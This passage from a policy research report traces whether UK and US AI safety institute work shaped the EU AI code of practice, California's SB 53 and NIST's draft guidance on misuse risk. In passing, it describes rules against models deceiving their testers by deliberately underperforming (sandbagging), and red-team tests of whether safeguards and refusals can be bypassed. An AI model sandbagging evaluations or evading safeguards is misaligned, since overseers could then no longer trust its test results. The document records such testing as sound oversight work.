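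Marta Ziosi, who co-wrote the brief, was also a vice-chair of Working Group 2. According to a footnote, work on the brief began before her involvement in the code and was unrelated to it. Her role in both still complicates any comparison of the two texts. Both the brief and the code's second draft propose mutual recognition of evaluation results, and her involvement could explain this without any influence from UK AISI.

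### Company policies and the Seoul commitments

At the end of the first draft, the chairs listed their sources. They called the AI Act the most important. Others included existing best practices, consultation responses, a workshop with providers, the G7 code of conduct, the Bletchley Declaration, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and "outputs from relevant government and standard-setting bodies". Those outputs may include institute publications, but the chairs did not name any.

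Leading AI companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, hosted by Britain and South Korea. They promised to assess the risks of their models before deployment, to consider the results of outside evaluations where appropriate, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Six months later, the first draft of the code required companies to define a level of severity at which risk would be "intolerable" without appropriate safeguards. The drafters had named the commitments as a source, and the clause shares their idea and an unusual word. The evidence that the commitments shaped this clause is stronger than the evidence that any institute shaped any of the evaluation provisions. The second draft replaced "intolerable" with "unacceptable", so someone comparing only the final text with the commitments would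 miss the shared wording.

The drafts show an even clearer link to company policies. The first draft suggested gathering evidence during training at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of computing power that also counts gains in efficiency. Anthropic had used a fourfold interval in its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published the same year, used a twofold one. In the second draft, the chairs changed their example to "every two- to four-fold increase", which covers both. Because the provider workshops are a documented route for company input, this is a traceable match with company practice. The final chapter no longer gives a figure.

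*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared each safety and security measure in the code's third draft with the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and model cards. For most of the measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies.

This makes company practice a plausible common source for much of the chapter, though requiring only a relevant passage is a loose standard. A company may mention elicitation without doing anything like what the code requires, and Stelling and colleagues did not set out to judge compliance. Their comparison also can't show where the companies got their practices. UK AISI had been testing companies' models and discussing the results with them. If a company improved its elicitation after one of those tests and described the new method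 in a model card, the method would count as industry practice in the comparison. The Seoul commitments raise a similar problem, because the British government both hosted the summit and ran the institute. Some institute influence may therefore have reached the code through sources that look independent.

The drafters could also have taken the case for more rigorous testing from private evaluators or from academics in the working groups. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, had already published the essay *We Need a Science of Evals*, which Thurnherr and colleagues cite alongside UK AISI's publications.

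### The evaluation provisions, graded one by one

The final chapter's most technically specific rules cover elicitation, which includes giving a model tools, better prompts or further training so that a weak test does not make a dangerous model look safe. Companies must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model. They must also minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by deliberately doing badly (sandbagging). The institutes had an interest in both problems. UK AISI's founding paper listed deception of a model's operators among its concerns in 2023, and the American institute published draft guidance on misuse in July 2024.

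The code's first draft already required strong elicitation about a week before NIST posted its account of the international network's pilot joint testing exercise in late November 2024. The requirement therefore can't have come from that publication, although officials could have shared the work earlier. The details about misusers and sandbagging appeared in the second draft, so the dates allow for institute influence on those. But companies and private evaluators were working on the same problems, and the techniques the drafters listed, such as fine-tuning and prompt engineering, were common knowledge in the field. The grade is resemblance because the content is too widely shared to count as distinctive, although Zacherl's role provides a plausible channel for influence.

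The case is weaker for scientific rigour. The first draft asked readers how to put "high scientific rigor" into practice, and the second answered with four qualities:

- internal validity, meaning that a result is accurate for the test itself;
- external validity, meaning that it also says something about the model's behaviour elsewhere;
- reproducibility, meaning that others can get the same result;
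- portability, meaning that other engineers can easily run the test on their own systems.

Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility are standard terms in research methods. The chairs wrote that they wanted evaluations to meet the standards of scientific peer review, which explains those terms better than anything an institute published. Portability more closely resembles something an institute promoted. UK AISI had released Inspect, its free software for building and running evaluations, and the second draft recommended building on open-source evaluation standards. The draft also set a target for larger companies to make 25% of their evaluations fully portable. The final text dropped the portability requirement and only suggests that using public tools can help show reproducibility.

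The final chapter suggests that evaluators have a doctorate or equivalent experience, a published evaluation method, or three years' work in a relevant field. Any technical employer might write a similar list, so it shows at most a resemblance to institute methods. The rules on evaluators' access are closer to what an institute would ask for. They cover a model's internal activity, its written reasoning and, where it exists, a version without the usual safeguards. UK AISI would benefit from all of these when it tests a model before release, but so would any other serious evaluator, so the access rules also show only a resemblance.

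The suggestion that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations is the clause most like the invented 150-hour rule. The number could have come from an institute's experience of testing models to a company's launch schedule, or it could be a convenient round figure, since 20 business days is about a working month. The drafters used the same figure elsewhere in the appendix for how long a company might advertise for an external evaluator, which makes the second explanation more likely. Without a source for the number, the clause's grade remains "resemblance".

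The rule on external evaluators changed direction twice. Some commenters on the first draft wanted stricter requirements for outside testing, while others wanted it to be voluntary. Companies feared that compulsory testing would become a system of prior approval. The chairs responded by limiting the requirement to certain cases, which they said fitted their reading of the Act's recital 114. According to techUK (2025), a British trade association, the third draft stressed that companies needed to use independent experts. The final chapter makes external evaluation the default, with two exceptions.

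UK AISI's pre-deployment tests had shown that outside evaluation was practical, which may have encouraged the drafters. But they attributed the first change to the comments they received and the text of the Act, and the Seoul commitments had also mentioned outside evaluation. The requirement for outside evaluation resembles UK AISI's practice, but this evidence doesn't establish that the practice influenced it. The second draft also gave government bodies a role, which was later dropped.

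Safeguard testing is a more promising candidate for institute influence. The first draft only required companies to report how well their mitigations worked. The final chapter requires them to test mitigations under adversarial pressure, such as attempts to retrain the model or use prompts to bypass its refusals. They must consider whether the mitigations work as planned, whether anyone has got round them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. UK AISI named safeguards as an evaluation priority in 2023 and had published principles for evaluating them by March 2025, when Thurnherr and colleagues cited those principles. The timing is therefore consistent with UK AISI having influenced the added detail. However, Article 55 already required adversarial testing, and companies had their own reasons to study attacks on their safeguards. This counts as a resemblance, though a close comparison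 of wording might raise or lower the grade.

The chapter's list of evaluation methods hardly changed between November 2024 and July 2025. It includes question-and-answer sets, benchmarks, red teaming and studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful. One unusual item is "proxy evaluations for classified materials", which are tests that stand in for ones that would reveal state secrets. Someone from a government institute that worked with security agencies might well think of that, but so might someone from a company that had tested its models for nuclear risks with a government's help. The list resembles the institutes' methods, but the resemblance doesn't show that it came from them.

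The list of risks that companies must always assess has a misleading resemblance to UK AISI's early priorities. The final chapter names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first three were among those priorities. Large-scale discrimination was on the list in the first two drafts but not in the final one, and between the second draft and the final text UK AISI changed its name and said that it would not focus on bias. But discrimination stayed in the final chapter as a risk that companies have to consider, so the change was smaller than it looks. In the second draft, the drafters explained that they chose risks with wide international recognition. They gave four examples of that recognition, none of them an institute's evaluation: the G7 code of conduct, an OECD paper, a United Nations report and the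 interim version of what became the International AI Safety Report.

Even without UK AISI, the drafters would probably have written an appendix with much the same headings. Article 55 required evaluation and adversarial testing, and companies already had policies on most of the rest. The institute's most plausible contribution is better details, through Zacherl and perhaps Rajkumar.

### Records that would settle the open cases

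The published drafts show when some of the wording changed but seldom who asked for it. Better records exist, since participants could comment at each meeting or in writing within two weeks, and the European Commission promised everyone in the process minutes of the chairs' workshops with companies. Those minutes would be most useful for testing the rival explanation, because they should show which provisions companies proposed or resisted. An investigator looking for the institutes' influence would mainly need the written comments and the working groups' unpublished drafts.

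| Open question | Record to look for | What would raise the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Did any institute comment on the code? | Lists of participants; the 427 consultation submissions and 354 responses to the first draft | An institute's submission proposing wording that later appears in the code |
| Who proposed matching misusers' elicitation abilities? | Working Group 2's comments and edits between the first and second drafts | A note or comment citing an institute's evaluation work |
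| Where did 20 business days come from? | Versions of the clause on evaluators' resources, with drafters' comments | A calculation based on how long institute tests took |
| Who suggested proxy tests for classified material? | Working Group 2's papers from October and November 2024 | A proposal from Zacherl or another participant that refers to institute practice |
| What was the model for the safeguard-testing clause? | Versions written after UK AISI published its principles | The same unusual distinctions or order of steps, with a link to the principles |
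| Why did the reference to government bodies as evaluators disappear? | Comments on the second draft; the AI Office's legal advice to the chairs | Nothing, since this concerns an assigned role, but it would show how the drafters regarded the institutes |

Emails between the AI Office and UK AISI would help with all of these, especially any from before 14 November 2024, because much of the appendix's basic structure was in place by then. The chairs worked as independent experts, so the Commission may not hold their private notes. Zacherl is the obvious person to interview. An email or marked-up draft from the time would make any recollection much more convincing.

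## Following citations of the International AI Safety Report

The EU code credits no institute with an evaluation method, but it cites the International AI Safety Report, which UK AISI helped to produce. The report is easier to trace through official texts than most institute work because officials usually cite it by name. The strength of a citation as evidence of UK AISI's influence depends on how much of the report is the institute's own work.

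### Who writes the report

The report reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, thirty countries agreed to support such a review, and Britain, as host, commissioned it. Yoshua Bengio, who also helped lead the drafting of the EU code, has chaired every edition.

The interim edition, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), had contributions from 75 experts and was published in May 2024, before a summit in Seoul. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had 96 contributors and was published in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. Two short updates followed that year, the First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) in October and the Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report*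 (2025) in November. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full edition in February 2026, before a summit in India.

UK AISI hosts the report's secretariat and shares it with Mila, Bengio's institute. The 2026 edition lists nine secretariat staff from UK AISI and five from Mila. A press release by the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), describes the secretariat's job as operational support. No writer in any of the three main editions gives UK AISI as an affiliation. The writers came mostly from universities and research organisations and had full discretion over the content. More than 30 governments and international bodies now nominate members of an advisory panel that comments on drafts.

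UK AISI therefore deserves only part of the credit for the report. The report would probably not exist without the British government, and the institute had some opportunity to influence its content. In the interim edition, the secretariat thanked the institute and four other British organisations for comments and feedback. But the report mostly summarises other people's research. When a policy text relies on a passage in the report, UK AISI deserves credit for the finding only if the passage rests on the institute's own tests. The references for the passage show whether it does.

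### Finding and sorting the citations

Citations of the report may appear in statutes, explanatory notes, official reports, debates and summit declarations. American laws often begin with "findings", in which legislators state the facts and purposes behind the law. American legislative committees also publish analyses of bills, often with footnotes.

A search for citations of the International AI Safety Report has to cover every title the report has had. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites the January 2025 edition mainly under a shortened form of its 2024 title, "International Scientific Report on AI". A search of the California report's opening chapter for the current title would find a definition of artificial general intelligence but miss the pages that rely most on the International AI Safety Report.

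The edition cited also matters, because the 2026 edition was narrowed to risks from the most capable models and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. A text that credits the report with a finding on bias is almost certainly using an earlier edition. The 2026 edition also notes that a few jurisdictions had begun turning voluntary risk management into legal requirements, so a passage in it that resembles a law may be a description of that law.

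After finding citations of the report, the next step is to sort them by whether they support a specific rule, support a general statement of risk, or merely acknowledge that the report exists.

The citation in the EU code's second draft comes closest to supporting a specific rule, because the drafters used it to justify the list of risks that companies had to assess. But it can't explain the list, because the interim edition also covers job losses, privacy and copyright, none of which is among the four risks that companies must always assess under the final text. The drafters also had three other sources for the same point, and Bengio, one of the code's chairs, had also worked on the report.

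Citations for general statements of risk are more common. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a July 2025 staff analysis of a bill on advanced AI, quotes the report at length. Courtesy mentions are easy to recognise. For example, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* page introduces the second edition and names the Australians who contributed to it.

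| Date | Document | Passage | What the citation does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments due 15 January 2025 | EU code of practice, second draft | Names the interim edition as one of four signs that the chosen risks have international recognition | Supports a list of risks in a rule |
| 29 January 2025 | Letter from the British science secretary to a select committee | Encloses the report and predicts that it will be "an important resource for policymakers worldwide" | Delivers the report |
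| 17 June 2025 | California report (Bommasani and colleagues) | Says that its account of AI's capabilities and risks will "build directly upon" the report | Supports a general statement of risk |
| 16 July 2025 | Analysis of SB 53 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection) | Quotes the report twice on the difficulty of making policy with little evidence | Supports a general statement of risk and an argument for the bill |
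| Updated 1 June 2026 | Government web page (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources) | Summarises the 2026 edition and lists Australian contributors | Courtesy mention |

Mentions in summit declarations and UN documents need particular caution, because the governments and organisations behind them helped to produce the report. Summit governments asked for it, and ministers from South Korea, France and India, the hosts of later summits, wrote forewords. The UN nominated a member of the advisory panel. A clause that adopted one of the report's definitions or findings would be better evidence of influence than one that welcomed the report. The UN's work can also influence the report. Bengio wrote in the 2026 foreword that the report's narrower scope would help it complement the work of the UN's new scientific panel on AI.

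### From the report to a California statute

The best-documented chain of citations leads to California. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most powerful models. Newsom then asked three academic and policy leaders to advise on what the state should do instead. According to the Governor of California (2025), they were to develop "workable guardrails" from an empirical, science-based analysis of advanced models. Their working group published a draft in March 2025 and the final California report in June. It set out eight principles and took no position on any bill. In September, Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), Wiener's narrower successor to SB 1047. SB 53 is mainly about transparency.

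One phrase passed through all of these stages.

| Date | Document | Wording | Source given |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim edition (Bengio) | "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and society losing control" are among the risks that "could emerge" | The report's own summary |
| January 2025 | First full edition (Bengio) | Same list, with evidence now "gradually emerging" | The report's own summary |
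| June 2025 | California report (Bommasani and colleagues) | "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control" have "unclear but growing evidence" | International AI Safety Report |
| July 2025 | Wiener's statement, in the committee's analysis (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection) | Same phrase, as examples of "growing evidence for risk of severe harm" | California report |
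| September 2025 | SB 53, finding (j) (California Legislature) | "concern" about "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control" | None |

The working group credits the International AI Safety Report as a source. Bommasani and colleagues took from it three categories of risk (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks) and an account of what current models could do. They also took up what Bengio calls the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may produce useless rules, while waiting for proof may leave society unprepared.

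Rishi Bommasani and Deborah Raji belonged to both reports' writing teams, Percy Liang and Dawn Song were senior advisers on both, and Bengio reviewed the California draft. This overlap gave the international report a clear way to influence the California report, but it also means that the California report might have described the risks in much the same way if the international report had never existed.

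Small changes in wording can show which version a later writer used. According to the key findings of the January 2025 edition, some experts thought AI could cause society-wide harm "within the next few years". The parallel sentence in the California report reads "within the next few months", so anyone who later repeated "months" probably took it from that report.

The Assembly committee's analysis also has a footnote to the International AI Safety Report on a passage that seems to come from the California report. The passage summarizes the three risk categories, and its wording closely follows the California report, including the term "foundation models" where the international report uses "general-purpose AI". The committee's staff did consult the international report too, since they cite its pages on AI agents and on the growth of computing power.

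The link from the California report to the statute is even stronger. In finding (c), the legislature credits the working group with "sound principles for policy", and in finding (o) it names the report. Finding (e) repeats the working group's fourth principle word for word, and four other findings closely follow the group's principles, with some changes. The working group had listed three key instruments for transparency: whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing. In finding (h), the legislature kept the first and third but left out third-party evaluations, which are the closest of the three to what an institute does.

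None of those principles comes from the International AI Safety Report, which recommends no specific policies, but finding (j) of the statute is a traceable match. Wiener had cut job losses from the list of risks and dropped the word "unclear", and the legislature wrote more cautiously of "concern". The finding also mentions "malicious uses and malfunctions", the first two of Bengio's three categories. It puts hacking first, as the international report does, whereas SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk puts weapons before cyberattacks. The legislature doesn't name the report, but the intermediate documents show how its material reached the statute.

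The evidence is much weaker for the rules that follow the findings. The California Legislature's text of the bill as introduced on 7 January 2025 is a one-sentence statement of intent, which says that future legislation might include the working group's findings. Those findings did not yet exist. AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, preserves a copy of the bill from 5 March. That version has no findings section, but it already protects whistleblowers who report risks from weapons, cyberattacks or models that evade control. The working group released its draft on 18 March, so the draft can't have been the source of the protections or the list of risks.

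The January 2025 edition of the international report was available by then, but the drafters had other possible sources. SB 53's opening finding nearly repeats that of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, so they evidently reused some of the earlier bill. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), written in June 2024 by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, opens with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned of losing control of AI systems. The legislature would probably have listed similar risks in SB 53 without the international report, though in different words.

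The source of the rules that Wiener added in July, after the California report came out, is better documented. Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, announced that the amendments would codify the working group's recommendations, and the Assembly committee described the bill's aim the same way. The international report contributed to those recommendations only indirectly. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that gaps in the evidence motivated their interest in public disclosure, access for outside researchers and reporting of harmful incidents. They also relied on other research and on the history of the internet, tobacco and energy industries. A California Senate press release, however, described SB 53 as a way to codify safety commitments that companies had already made voluntarily.

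UK AISI ran the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, and wording from the report reached a California statute. The report's phrase about hacking, biological attacks and loss of control summarises a large body of research, and nothing ties it to a particular institute test. The citations therefore don't show that any of UK AISI's own findings influenced the statute.

### Delivery to Parliament

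On 29 January 2025, the day the first full edition came out, Peter Kyle, then science secretary, sent a copy to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Kyle explained that Britain had commissioned the report and that the AI Safety Institute hosted its secretariat, and he promised to place copies in the libraries of both Houses. In the letter, he didn't name any policy that the report had changed or ask the committee to do anything with it.

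The letter proves that the committee's chair had access to the report, which is one condition for influence. It is almost no evidence that the committee used the report, because a minister would send Parliament a report the government had commissioned whether or not anyone was likely to act on it. Kyle predicted that policymakers worldwide would find the report important, but he was speaking as its sponsor. An investigator would next check the footnotes of the committee's later reports and its hearing transcripts for any of the report's findings that members used.

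Parliament also offers an example of the opposite problem, where an institute gets credit but the report isn't mentioned. Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records a House of Lords debate held exactly a year after Kyle's letter. Closing the debate, the minister, Baroness Lloyd, praised UK AISI for testing more than 30 models and said it shared evidence on the most serious risks with the Home Office and the National Cyber Security Centre. She mentioned the UN's scientific panel but not the International AI Safety Report. A search for citations of the report would miss her speech, although it describes a more direct route from the institute to policy.

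### Do citations only measure prestige?

There is good evidence that officials cite the report because of the names attached to it. The Assembly committee's staff introduced Bengio as one of the "godfathers of AI" and later mentioned his Turing Award and the report's nearly 100 experts from 30 countries. Bommasani and colleagues also described the international panel when explaining why they relied on the report.

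The committee's use of the evidence dilemma also supports the objection. Its staff quoted Bengio's passage in reply to critics who thought there was too little evidence to justify regulation. But the passage gives equal space to the danger of acting too early, so an opponent of SB 53 could have quoted it just as well. Legislators can't have learned from it which side to take, though it gave the bill's supporters a respectable way to present their case, which is the tactical use that Weiss described.

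Counting citations makes the problem worse because it treats repeated material as separate signs of influence. The passage on the evidence dilemma appears once in the California report and twice in the committee's analysis, and a later California Legislature analysis repeated Wiener's statement about growing evidence. Much of this material goes back to the working group's decision to rely on the international report. A count would also miss finding (j), which keeps the wording without a citation.

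A better test is to remove the citation and see what else in the document would change. The Australian page would have no subject, but no policy would be different. The EU code's list of risks would still have had three other sources. Bommasani and colleagues would have needed another basis for their account of AI's capabilities and risks, though the historical cases could have supported most of their principles. In the statute, finding (j) would probably have been worded differently, but the duties on developers would probably have been much the same.

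## NIST guidance on misuse risk and who has used it

It was hard to establish whether institute work had entered the EU code or the California statute at all. US AISI itself wrote NIST AI 800-1, "Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models", so this section looks at who outside NIST has used it.

The project goes back to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to establish guidelines for red teaming and for managing the risks of "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. One of its examples of such a task is helping a non-expert make a chemical weapon.

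NIST released the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), on 26 July 2024 and took comments until 9 September, according to *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), came out on 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration. The guidance is voluntary and covers only deliberate misuse, not accidents.

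### What a developer would do

The second draft has seven objectives. Each objective has practices, recommendations for carrying them out, and a list of documents that would show what the developer did.

Work on the first objective starts before training. The developer forecasts what the model will be able to do by studying similar models already in use, which US AISI calls proxy models. It then writes threat profiles, each of which names a possible attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker would have to complete, the points where the model would help, and the harm that could follow. The developer estimates how likely and serious each harm is, counting only the marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds beyond that posed by tools attackers already have.

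An appendix on cyber misuse shows how to calculate marginal risk. Suppose a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's working time. Each attack then takes 80% as long, so the attacker can attempt 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If attacks of that kind cost their victims $400 million a year (an invented figure), the marginal risk is 0.25 × $400 million, or $100 million a year. US AISI warned that reality is unlikely to be so simple. The extra targets may be harder to break into, or quicker attacks may attract more attackers.

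The second objective is for the developer to plan safeguards that match the model's expected capabilities. The third is to protect the model from thieves and insiders, if its safety depends partly on secrecy. The fourth is to test the model, and the fifth is to decide whether to release it, changing or delaying it if the remaining risk is too high. After release, the sixth objective is to monitor for misuse and protect outside researchers who report flaws, and the seventh is to publish transparency reports and share reports of misuse.

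Practice 4.2, on red teaming safeguards, illustrates the work involved. For example, a developer about to offer a model online might have a criminal group that breaks into company networks as one of its threat profiles. The developer would give a red team a goal, such as getting the model to help compromise a test network despite its safeguards. The test should be at least as easy as the real crime, so that the red team's failure gives some reassurance that the criminals would fail too. Failure at a harder task would be little evidence of that.

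The developer picks people able to succeed, considers how independent they are, and rewards them for completing the task. It considers waiving terms of service that would get in their way. It also compares the team's skills, time and resources with the criminals'. If the criminals could spend six months and the team has three weeks, the developer can compensate by giving the team more access to the model or splitting the task into easier pieces. It may run the test with and without safeguards. It also looks for the lowest level of access at which the team succeeds.

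Afterwards the developer should be able to produce a description of the risk, the goal, and the team's make-up, expertise, resources, access and time. A summary of the results should include how far the team got and how it interpreted the outcome. An outsider could use these records to check whether a company had followed the practice or only mentioned it.

### What changed between the drafts

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
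|---|---|---|
| Limits on risk | Set a threshold of unacceptable risk for each threat profile | Match safeguards to capabilities, considering the organisation's "risk tolerances" |
| Red teams | Rely on outside experts who are independent of the developer | Consider independence as one factor in choosing the team |
| Release decisions | Modify, delay or cancel | Modify or delay |
| Severe risk with no adequate safeguard | May be appropriate not to develop the model at all | May be appropriate to delay development |
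| Who should receive details of risk management | Independent recipients able to expose failings | Other developers, deployers and companies in the supply chain, as appropriate |
| Actors with specific advice | Mainly the first developer | Adds eight groups, from cloud providers to users |
| Testing methods | Short recommendations | Adds long appendices on measurement, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse |

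The second draft is far more detailed about measuring risk but less firm about what a developer should do with the result. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists five main improvements, including the appendices, clearer treatment of marginal risk and better support for developers of open models. It does not list that the draft dropped thresholds and weakened the wording on independence. *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, puts a recommendation on risk thresholds first among the five changes it requests.

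### Which comments made a difference

NIST credited more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society with improving the draft, but it didn't link any change to a particular comment. This is influence on the institute rather than by it, but the same tests apply.

The clearest case involves METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities. METR asked for fuller guidance on elicitation and on robust safeguards, according to a summary on the news aggregator PulseAugur. In the second draft, US AISI added a passage on elicitation in cyber tests, which advises testers to tune their prompts and tools on one set of tasks and measure the model on another. A footnote there cites METR's published guidelines but not its comment. US AISI might have used the guidelines even if METR had not commented, since it had already cited METR's work on elicitation in the first draft.

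In its *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*, IAPS, a think tank, asked US AISI to reorganise the objectives around a model's life cycle. US AISI kept the seven objectives in the same order but added a diagram placing them on the life cycle. The submission is a documented way IAPS could have influenced this change, but the evidence that it did is only that the diagram resembles part of what IAPS had asked for. The idea is common, and US AISI adapted the diagram from an OECD framework.

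Commenters sometimes requested, or took credit for, things that were already in the first draft. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) called for a way to report misuse after deployment. The first draft already had a practice on sending reports to incident databases, although US AISI later added channels for complaints from the public. The same group also asked for guidance on misuse that spreads through networks of AI agents, which the main text of the second draft does not include. The Center for AI Policy was pleased that NIST now presented the life cycle as iterative, as part of a change in line with its own earlier feedback, but the first draft had already called managing risk "an iterative process".

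The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in 2023 to promote open AI development, makes the broadest claim. It sent a detailed response in September 2024 and has since written that NIST "adopted many of our recommendations". The second draft did move in a direction the group would favour. For example, US AISI added "if necessary" to the objective on protecting models from unauthorised access, which matters to a developer that publishes its model's weights. It also replaced a heading about whether access to weights is "appropriate" with one about releasing a model in stages.

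The Alliance could have influenced these changes through its response, which is documented, and the timing is consistent with that. But the changes have other good explanations. In the first draft, US AISI had already told developers to compare a model with the alternatives available to attackers, citing an academic paper on open models. In the second draft, it credits its definition of marginal risk to that paper and to a report on open weights by another Commerce Department agency. Other industry groups had also sent recommendations, including a software trade association whose submission Abbate and Lekas summarised.

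The Alliance may be right that NIST did many of the things it asked for, but this doesn't show that NIST did them because the Alliance asked. The evidence so far shows a resemblance between the Alliance's requests and what NIST did. It would show a traceable match if an unusual phrase or example from the Alliance's response appeared in the second draft but not the first. Anyone can check by requesting the comments on both drafts under the Freedom of Information Act.

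### British work in the footnotes

US AISI cites UK AISI in two notes in the cyber appendix. In one, it uses the two institutes' 2024 joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to support the point that a model often does better with more computing time, for example if testers let it make several attempts and keep the best. In the other, it gives Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, as an example of a standard framework for evaluating agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps).

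The first note is an attributed use of joint British and American work, a grade that no evaluation provision in the EU code reached. The use is minor, because US AISI was partly citing itself and the note also credits the same technical detail to two academics. The Inspect note only gives an example of existing tools. The notes to the seven objectives themselves cite no UK AISI work.

The two institutes have continued to work together, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of a Chinese model, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test measured whether models could turn a known vulnerability into a working attack, which is close to what the cyber appendix calls direct measurement. US AISI wrote that appendix, so the assessment is not evidence that outsiders have used the guidance.

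### What happened to the draft

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. US AISI had also cited a statute, the National AI Initiative Act, as a basis for the guidance, so revocation didn't have to end the project. NIST kept the comment period open until 15 March. The Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, submitted its own research on 14 March in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025).

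NIST seems neither to have finished the document nor to have withdrawn it. A March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) describes it as an active initiative as of August 2025, which is weak evidence that anyone was still working on it. "Dormant" is probably the fairest description. NIST may no longer be able to decide alone whether to revive it, because in about April 2026 the Commerce Secretary invited two White House officials to help manage the centre, according to an account relayed by Reuters.

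The centre has since written separately about several subjects that 800-1 covered together. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST introduced the draft AI 800-2, on tests that a computer can run and score, and invited comments until 31 March 2026. AI 800-3 deals with statistics. The trade publication ExecutiveGov reported that it promotes generalised linear mixed models, which can measure the uncertainty in a test score more precisely and show something about the make-up of the test. For AI 800-4, NIST used workshops and a literature review to describe how organisations monitor models after release and what makes that difficult.

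NIST's newest draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, is dated 24 November 2026. It uses "SI", for "super intelligence", as Trump's September order requires. Uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something, took up part of one table and a few other passages in 800-1. The centre may have stopped publishing its research, as the Associated Press reported, but it still issues guidance on methods.

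Other parts of NIST have taken up incident reporting and response. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a May meeting on incidents, including misuse, with more than 400 participants. NIST's planned next steps include updating its general guide to cybersecurity incidents and exploring new resources for model developers.

These later documents cover measurement, monitoring and incidents. None of them addresses how much risk a developer should accept or when it should hold a model back, which are the subjects of Objectives 2 and 5. US AISI had already softened its advice on these questions in the second draft. NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)* describes the centre's new remit as developing guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems and evaluating capabilities that may threaten national security. That remit gives the centre less reason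 to tell companies how to make release decisions.

Its work on agents follows the same pattern. According to an anonymous online guide, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, a request for information on agent security was issued on 8 January 2026 and an AI Agent Standards Initiative started on 17 February. The initiative supports industry-led standards, research, guidelines and contact with outside groups. In November, NIST's specialists in attacks on machine learning released a draft classification of attacks on agents, which NIST hopes will inform future standards (NIST, 2026). These specialists are concerned with people who attack the AI system itself, whereas 800-1 was mainly concerned with people who use a model to harm others.

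### Citing the draft and following it

A company can cite 800-1 without changing its practices. Following it takes staff and money and should leave records. The table shows what citing and following the guidance would each look like for four kinds of possible user.

| Possible user | Citing 800-1 | Following 800-1 |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | A safety policy lists it as a reference | A test report gives the red team's goal, access and time, and compares them with an attacker's |
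| State legislature | A law mentions "national standards" in general | A law or regulation adopts an identifiable practice |
| Federal agency | A guide lists it as further reading | A contract requires a supplier to provide the records listed under a practice |
| Foreign drafter | A crosswalk (a table matching two frameworks) sets it beside local rules | A clause uses its distinctive content, and a record shows how it got there |

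Company policies that match the guidance are easy to misread as evidence of uptake, because US AISI borrowed from company policies when it wrote the guidance. In the first draft, a note on threat profiles cites the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic, a smaller developer. Another note cites Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports on their own models as support for publishing test results. If one of these companies lists its main threats or publishes its evaluations, it is probably continuing what it did before the guidance existed.

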